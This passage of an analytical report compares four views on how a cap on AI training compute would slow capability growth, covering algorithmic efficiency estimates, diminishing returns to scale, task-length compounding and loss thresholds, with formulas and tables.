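A developer under such a cap could use its spare training compute for experiments, but this would not help it much. Even if it moved the entire tenth, experimental compute would rise only once, by about 11 per cent.

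However, 0.63 is probably too high for a cap that lasts many years. If experiments begin at nine times the compute of the largest run and keep growing fivefold a year, after five years they use about 2,800 times as much as the largest run the cap permits. In the model, each further multiple of experimental compute is as useful as the last, but no developer has ever worked with a ratio close to that. If experiments became less useful, the relative pace would fall towards 0.29, and it could fall below that if they stopped contributing.

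A cap on all research compute, rather than on the largest run, would avoid this uncertainty. But regulators would have to measure thousands of small experiments and separate them from the work of serving customers, which can run on the same chips.

### Adding researchers to the model

So far the model treats experimental compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also worked out a variant in which algorithmic progress depends on the number of human researchers as well:

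growth of A = (λ/β) × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of researchers)

The weights come from earlier estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In this variant, halving compute growth while the staff keeps growing cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Reversing the weights, so that compute has 0.67, changes the cut only slightly, to about 47 per cent. If hiring slowed as much as compute growth, the original result would hold.

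Researchers make more difference under the example cap, which reduces compute growth by more than half. Putting its numbers into both versions of the model gives these results:

| What the cap limits | Inputs to research | Relative pace | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either version | 1 | 7 months | 380 times |
| Training and experiments | Compute only | 0.29 | 24 months | 5.5 times |
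| Training and experiments | Compute and researchers | 0.37 | 19 months | 9 times |
| Training only | Compute only | 0.63 | 11 months | 43 times |
| Training only | Compute and researchers | 0.52 | 13 months | 22 times |

Including researchers in the model reduces the estimated effect of a cap on all research compute, because hiring continues and sustains some progress. But it increases the estimated effect of a cap on training compute alone, because staff numbers grow more slowly than compute, so better methods account for less of the uncapped growth and larger training runs for more.

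### If AI systems do the research

The table assumes that human staff grow at a steady rate. AI systems that could do the work of researchers might grow in number far faster, and each improvement in them would speed up the search for the next. This loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of chips, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity. Their main model excludes it by assuming that experimental compute is the only constraint, so extra labour of any kind adds nothing. They say the model holds only until such a singularity begins, if one does.

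The assumption is open to dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion, but its strength depends on how much clever researchers can achieve with fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill, 2026) used a rough calculation from existing data to find that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but seems to be getting stronger. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham added that shortages of data, compute or experiments might cut an acceleration short, but that the evidence for such shortages is not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

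The power law could also fail at the upper end. A system able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, and no power law reaches infinity at a finite amount of compute. METR (2026) considers this a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, though it has little data on when or how sharply. If so, γ would rise with effective compute, and a cap would delay the longest time horizons by less than the constant-γ calculation suggests.

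In METR's original work on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues, including Becker, expected a milder slowdown than strict proportionality would imply. They thought limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat", and that companies would make up part of the difference by investing more in algorithms.

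## Second view: better algorithms keep capability rising under the cap

Under a cap on physical compute, developers could still get more out of each operation. On the second view, this would keep capability rising quickly even while training runs grew slowly. The proportional model also includes better methods but ties their pace to the growth of experimental compute, whereas the second view assumes algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate regardless of that growth.

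This argument predates the current pacing proposals. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest training runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and about a million times as much effective compute. Better methods would then multiply effective compute by about 1,000, as much as the larger runs would. CNAS concluded that restrictions on compute would probably slow the spread of AI capabilities but not stop it.

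On this view, a cap's effect depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How to measure a better method

Researchers can measure a new method's efficiency gain by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same loss or benchmark score. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a better method shifts the whole line to the left by the size of this gain. For example, at the scale of the largest models of the time, Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data needed two to four times as much compute as Chinchilla's to reach the same loss.

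Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models that developers have already released. Training models with old and new methods side by side at full scale would give the cleanest measurement, but it is too expensive. For each released model, researchers need a release date, a measure of performance and a figure for training compute, which is often an outside estimate.

### Pretraining up to 2023: about 3 times a year

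The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their results on standard collections of English text. They then altered the Chinchilla law so that each parameter and each training token counted for more as the years passed:

effective N = N × e^(pt) and effective D = D × e^(qt)

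where t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are the rates at which methods improve their use of parameters and data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate p + q.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times.

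At the central rate, algorithmic efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it contributed more. The efficiency figure is also extrapolated. No pair of models in the data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues doubted that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one.

The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. But the estimate covers only pretraining, leaving out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later stages, which have since become much more important.

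### Benchmark scores: about 6 times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, with the method that also produces the ECI, and related each model's score to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes three steps.

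1. Find k from models that share their methods and differ in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
2. Subtract k × ln(compute) from the score of each frontier model. What remains is b, which rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. Raising b by 0.297 has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate therefore attributes to better methods any progress that compute does not explain, and a small change in k changes it a lot. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone implies a gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply 20×. Across the three model families, the range is 1× to 50× when statistical uncertainty is included. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7× at the capability frontier, though this probably attributes to compute some of the progress that came from better methods. A regression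 on both compute and release date gives 20×.

The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held constant, better methods would still have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual pace. Because k is uncertain, the 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Catching up: 16 to 60 times a year

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI and how governments might control it. The post uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it identifies the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. A line through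 these models shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell.

The median fall across the levels was 16 times a year. An average weighted towards the levels the author trusted most was 57 times, rounded to 60 in the title. Individual levels ranged from 2 times to 30,000 times. The highest figure is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. The author acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. The author's own estimate for catch-up progress was 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

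A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had used vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 times a year and the weighted average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remained, including that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. But the commenter agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

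Prices suggest a slower pace. MIRI cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and that better methods accounted for about a factor of 3 after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the factor of 3 is close to the pretraining estimate but is based on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

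### Why catching up is faster than advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that models already have. It can differ a great deal from frontier progress, which is the extra capability that better methods give to the largest training runs.

Once a model reaches a new level, developers can use its answers to train smaller ones, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it depends on a more capable model that already exists and doesn't help the largest run reach a new level. Competitors also learn from the first model to reach a level that it can be done, and sometimes how. That first model may have used more compute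 than necessary, which makes the next one look like a large advance.

The rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier is the relevant one for a cap, because a cap limits the largest training runs and is meant to delay abilities that no model yet has. The catch-up rate helps show how soon smaller developers could reproduce those abilities. A cap might also slow catching up, since developers could distill only from models within the limit or from larger ones trained before the cap took effect.

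The frontier rate is much harder to measure, because somebody would have to train a frontier-sized model with old methods to observe it directly. MIRI also raises the possibility that returns to compute diminish steeply at the frontier. A better method there could then be worth an enormous amount of extra compute, which would favour the second view.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives evidence against this view. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold in total. Better methods had their largest effects below the frontier. If compute grew fivefold a year and the same proportions held, shared methods would raise efficiency only about 1.5-fold a year. This estimate excludes each developer's private improvements, which could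 be substantial.

After reviewing most of these estimates, Epoch AI put the overall improvement in efficiency at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led both of the Ho papers, suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and he doubts that changes in architecture could explain so much. A cap on physical compute restricts neither data nor algorithms, so the distinction makes little difference to its effect.

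### The product of compute and methods

The yearly growth factors of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply:

growth of effective compute = growth of physical compute × growth of algorithmic efficiency

With methods improving 3 times a year, effective compute grows 1.58 × 3 = 4.7 times a year under the example cap and 5 × 3 = 15 times without it. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then

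relative pace = log 4.7 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.58

The cap slows the growth of physical compute by 71 per cent, but it slows capability growth by only 42 per cent. Faster improvement in methods weakens the cap further:

| Yearly gain from methods | Effective growth under the cap | Effective growth without the cap | Relative pace under the cap | Relative pace if training compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
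| 3 times | 4.7 times | 15 times | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 6 times | 9.5 times | 30 times | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 10 times | 16 times | 50 times | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 16 times | 25 times | 80 times | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 60 times | 95 times | 300 times | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The last two rows use catch-up rates and probably overstate what would happen at the frontier. Shared improvements alone imply the lowest rate, 1.5 times a year, which gives a relative pace of 0.42. On this view, even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would achieve little, as the final column shows. If methods improved sixfold a year, capability under a freeze would still grow at more than half its uncapped pace.

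Over five years, a developer under the cap could go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the larger run would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the starting year's methods. That is nearly as much as the physical compute an uncapped developer would use by then. Better methods would therefore raise the capped developer's capability, but the uncapped developer would have them too and would still be ahead by a factor of about 300.

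If the cap covers only training runs, this result of 0.58 is close to the 0.63 from the compute-only version of the proportional model, in which experiments also grow freely. If the cap covers experiments too, the proportional model gives 0.29, but the second view still gives 0.58 because it assumes that methods would improve just as fast.

### The same example in ECI points

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the ECI has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the growth at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Multiplying 15 points by the relative pace gives about 8.6 points a year under the cap if methods improve threefold each year, and 9.9 if they improve sixfold. A gain that now takes a year would take about 21 months in the first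 case and 18 in the second. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, which lowers the capped figures to 8.1 and 9.3.

This conversion assumes that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* appear to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But better methods may steepen the line as well as shift it, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

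It also assumes that the cap does not affect algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, argues that limits on compute alone would probably not slow this progress dramatically, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains depend on scale.

The jump from 8 to 15 points a year is some evidence for the second view. Suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, that methods improved threefold a year before the jump, and that a tenfold increase in effective compute always added the same number of points. Methods would then have to improve about 32-fold a year to produce the later pace, and the relative pace under the cap would be 0.77.

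One change of slope is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The acceleration also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a single change of approach may not keep producing gains at the same rate.

### Capping effective compute instead

Supporters of a cap could reply that the limit should apply to effective compute, a measure much like the "effective training footprint" in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. If effective compute could grow by a factor of 1.58 a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the largest run would have to use 47 per cent less physical compute each year. After five years it would use 4 per cent of the original amount. The relative pace would be 0.2 ÷ 1.18, or about 0.17. Letting effective compute triple each year would instead hold physical compute constant and give a relative pace of 0.41.

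Regulators could approximate this with a limit on physical compute that they revise as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting a compute threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient, and warns that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. Such revisions always come late, because regulators can't measure a more efficient model until it exists.

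The harder problem is measurement, because a regulator can count operations but has to estimate efficiency. If one regulator assumed that efficiency improves 3 times a year and another assumed 60 times, their estimates would differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. A single rate for the whole industry would also treat developers unequally. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute developers needed for the same capability differed by up to 61 times. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best methods, since disclosing an improvement would shrink their allowance.

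AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies, mainly to decide when to test a model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a fourfold increase takes about six months without the example cap and eleven months with it.

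A rough estimate is good enough for timing tests, because an error only makes a test somewhat early or late. Under a legal ceiling, the same error could decide whether a training run was lawful. The figures in company policies were not meant for that use. Anthropic's policy put the gain from post-training improvements at threefold a year, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate given without any reasoning.

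## Third view: returns to compute diminish, so restraint costs little capability

Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before. On the third view, developers can therefore give up much of their compute and lose little capability.

### Poor returns to scale

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how poor the returns to compute are. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 means that accuracy rises as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Ord does not think better methods change this pattern. A method that is three times as efficient needs a third of the compute to reach any given accuracy, but doubling that accuracy still takes about a million times as much.

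The factor of a million depends on a formula in which loss has no minimum. The Chinchilla law includes a minimum loss of 1.69. Under that law, halving the reducible loss, the part above the minimum, takes about 90 times the compute, but a model with a total loss of 1.85 could never halve that total.

Scores on fixed tests also flatten out. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fitted a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and found a ceiling near 95 per cent. For the largest models, ten times the compute added only one or two percentage points.

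### Why a small budget might catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) bases a forecast on diminishing returns. It models two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. One multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, while the other, the "meek" developer, never raises it. For both, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore multiplies by about 14 each year for the first developer and by 3.9 for the second.

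Their version of the Chinchilla law is loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), so the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the starting compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap widens at first as the bigger spender pulls ahead. Later it narrows, because that developer has almost no reducible loss left to remove and the other is still removing some. With these constants the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although one developer now spends about $340 million on a run and the other still spends $1,000. The timing depends heavily on the exponent: with one close to Kaplan and colleagues', the peak comes only after about ten years.

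Gundlach and colleagues also let investment growth slow or stop after five years, which is close to what a cap would do. The loss gap hardly changed. They conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading widely.

The same calculation applies to the example cap. Suppose both developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP and methods improve threefold a year. The gap in loss between the capped and uncapped developers then peaks at about 0.03 after three years and falls to 0.01 after ten, when the uncapped developer's training run is 100,000 times larger.

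The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, and found that the gap had narrowed a lot. But testing the argument about training budgets requires comparing models by training compute. Gundlach and colleagues used model size as the closest available substitute, and the results were inconclusive, with some sign that the gap was constant or growing.

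They also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning. That uncertainty now applies to much of the work at the frontier. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026), American companies use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

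### What a slowdown would cost the leader

In December 2026 an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, used diminishing returns to assess a common objection to pacing, that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. The article starts with an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage should give the American developers a 13-month lead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models.

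The measured lead is about seven months, and the article adds two because American companies often hold back their best models. It also predicts that Chinese progress would slow if American progress did, because a slower leader gives followers less to copy. Followers save money by copying proven methods and by buying training data months later at a fraction of the price. The article concludes that restrictions on American companies' inputs would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The Hindustan Times report gives a lead of three to six months, which could almost double without distillation.

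Estimates of the lead that extra compute provides vary. A 13-month lead from 16 times the compute implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that a tenfold compute advantage provides a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of only 3 to 10 times a year. The slower the growth, the longer a developer needs to regain whatever it gives up through restraint.

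### A one-off cut and a growth cap

A developer that gives up a share of its compute makes a one-off cut, after which growth can resume at its old rate, whereas a growth cap lowers the rate itself. The argument from diminishing returns applies much better to the cut than to the cap. The difference is clear when both are measured as delay, meaning how long ago an unrestricted developer had the effective compute that the restricted one has now.

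For a one-off cut,

delay = log(compute before ÷ compute after) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

A developer that gives up 75 per cent of its training compute has a quarter as much as a developer that keeps all of it, a gap of 0.60 orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. The delay is then 0.60 ÷ 1.18 = 0.51 years, or about six months. It is still about six months a decade later, because both developers' effective compute has grown at the same rate.

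For a growth cap,

delay after t years = t × (1 − relative pace)

With threefold gains from methods, the relative pace under the example cap is 0.58, so the delay grows by about five months every year.

| Years since the start | Compute shortfall after a 75% cut | Delay from the cut | Compute shortfall under the example cap | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6 months | 3 times | 5 months |
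| 5 | 4 times | 6 months | 300 times | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 4 times | 6 months | 100,000 times | 4.3 years |

After about 14 months, the cap causes the longer delay of the two policies. All these figures assume that neither policy affects algorithmic progress. If less compute also meant fewer experiments, both delays would be longer.

The cap delays a milestone by longer than it might appear from the table, because the capped developer must cover the remaining distance at the slower pace. If an unrestricted developer would reach a milestone in T years, the capped developer would reach it T × (1 ÷ relative pace − 1) years later. The delay is about nine months for a milestone one year away and 3.7 years for one five years away.

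ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) uses a similar measure for an American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The measure, "months of compute delay," is how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. It counts only physical compute. According to the article, the effect on capability is likely to be smaller, because distillation and stolen models can make up for some of the missing chips.

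A one-off cut of 75 per cent would use up six months of America's seven-to-nine-month lead over China. Under the example cap, American developers would lose the whole lead in 16 to 21 months if Chinese developers kept advancing at the uncapped pace. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress also slowed, but the argument would then rely on China's dependence on American models instead of on diminishing returns.

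### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

Under the cap, the gap in loss between the capped and uncapped developers starts to shrink after three years, but the capped developer takes longer and longer to reach each loss the uncapped developer has already reached. The uncapped developer's later improvements in loss are tiny, and restraint sacrifices little capability only if they do not matter.

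Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that they can matter a great deal. Suppose a task consists of a series of steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The task length that the model completes half the time is therefore

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

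Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lengthens the task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. A further increase of 0.05 percentage points doubles that length. A test of single steps would show progress slowing almost to a halt, even as the model became able to do much longer tasks.

Even with compounding, the extra accuracy takes a lot of compute. If task length grows in inverse proportion to the reducible loss, as in Fogelson and colleagues' argument, the Chinchilla exponent implies that a tenfold longer task requires about 3 million times the effective compute. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured implies only about 170 times, which would take 1.9 years to reach without the cap and 3.3 years with it.

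The cap's apparent effect depends on how capability is measured. Over five years, the time horizon would grow 380-fold without a cap and 30-fold at a relative pace of 0.575, but the capped and uncapped developers' losses would differ by less than 0.03. A one-off 75 per cent cut in compute would leave the time horizon, at any date, a little over half as long as it would have been without the cut.

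Gundlach and colleagues partly anticipated this. When they required two to five correct exam answers in a row, the bigger spender kept its advantage for longer. But their fitted curve levelled off at about 80 per cent accuracy on a single answer, so even a perfect predictor of text would get five in a row only about a third of the time. Their calculation therefore could not show what happens as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

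### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models stay accurate over more turns, using a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without working through the problem first.

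All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish, though Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

Models also did worse on later turns, contrary to the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. This was partly because their input had grown longer and partly because it contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did well with long, correct histories, but they still made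 more errors when the history contained errors.

Training models to reason before answering removed this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six.

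These results support the objection that short tests hide useful progress, but they are weaker evidence that a cap on training compute would prevent that progress. The largest improvements came from reasoning, which the example cap would restrict only if regulators counted the reinforcement learning used to develop it as training.

Later work questions how well the formula describes real tasks. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a system's success on each short stage, using those rates to predict its success on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with the result. If ten stages each succeed 95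 per cent of the time, the whole task should succeed about 60 per cent of the time. A result of 40 per cent would mean that something besides compounding made the long task harder.

Systems can also do better than their accuracy per step suggests. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a run of 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. A system with 99 per cent accuracy per step and no way to correct mistakes would complete such a run only 14 per cent of the time. The system in the paper made its arithmetic more reliable by repeating calculations and comparing the answers, which does not require a larger training run.

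### Capabilities with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the "meek models" paper, restrict its conclusion to certain measures of capability. They prove that if a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent on an exam, the gap between two developers eventually closes even if one's compute grows exponentially faster. Without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The time horizon rises much faster than that, and so does any index that is linear in the logarithm of compute.

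Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, this engineer eventually gains almost nothing from a larger model. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, and benefits from every increase in scale.

Harmful uses divide in the same way. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous substance, most of the harm possible from that ability is already possible, and a more capable model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues expect limits on compute to delay such an ability but not to block it permanently. The number of targets an attacker can reach, or the speed of an attack, may have no comparable ceiling. In those cases, a developer with more compute could stay ahead for as long as its compute kept growing faster than others'.

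## Fourth view: new abilities appear at particular levels of loss

On the fourth view, models gain new abilities as their loss falls past particular levels. The late improvements in loss that a cap would rule out may therefore matter most, whereas on the third view they are too small to matter much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the main case for the fourth view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026.

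Pachocki divides AI development into two stages. Pretraining produces a predictor of text whose abilities nobody designed and few can foresee. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw those abilities out. Benchmarks are a poor guide to the first stage over long periods, because GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests of GPT-3's day and most modern tests would be pointless for GPT-2. OpenAI has instead kept tracking log-perplexity, the loss on data held back from training. Pachocki published values for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and tied abilities to them:

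| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Not named | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Not named | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
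| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Expected | Unknown |

The probabilities are geometric means, calculated as e^(−loss).

The mathematical results are Pachocki's most striking example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, it began getting one solution after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining research could come as soon as 2027, which would make loss fall even faster.

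He therefore wants developers to agree on a level of loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, that they will not go below until they can monitor AI systems better. One milestone for monitoring might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he named neither a first limit nor a date. Pachocki's limit would move only when monitoring improved, whereas a growth cap permits more training compute every year regardless of what safety researchers achieve.

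### What the loss values measure

OpenAI's test set comes from its internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the models do not train on. A value of 0.76 is therefore an average error in predicting one company's code, and cannot be compared with the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.69 for general text. Pachocki gives no values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code a poor test of their general ability.

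OpenAI has measured loss on its code for years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on such a dataset shortly after training began. It fitted

loss = a × C^b + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where b is negative and c is the floor. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI chose loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures when models differ widely in compute.

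The company also tried to predict an ability directly. For problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, it fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

using models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, with α and k as positive constants. The forecasts were good for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. But the method works only for problems that every smaller model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It cannot forecast an ability that the smaller models lack altogether, which is the kind that most concerns Pachocki.

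### Earlier evidence for thresholds

Some experimental evidence that abilities depend on loss predates Pachocki's post. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks, including reading comprehension, general knowledge, exams and mathematical word problems.

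Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two of exam questions and two of mathematical problems), no model beat chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, rather than as right or wrong. Researchers still dispute whether such thresholds come from the models or from the tests.

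Du and colleagues described these abilities with a simple formula, in which η is the threshold and chance performance counts as zero:

performance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

This can be combined with a scaling law. If loss = E + k × C^(−x), a model reaches the threshold when its training compute is

C* = (k ÷ (η − E))^(1/x)

For given methods, a threshold in loss is therefore also a threshold in compute, C*. A cap delays when the largest run reaches C*. Better methods reduce k, which lowers C* so that a smaller run can reach it.

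The same results weaken the claim that a cap would leave the size of each jump unchanged. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, and slower growth in compute would have slowed that climb. Pachocki's mathematical example may look more abrupt than it was, because OpenAI switched from one model to another and he describes none in between. If developers under a cap released models as often as before, each would be a smaller advance on the last, and people would have more chances to notice a new ability while it was still weak.

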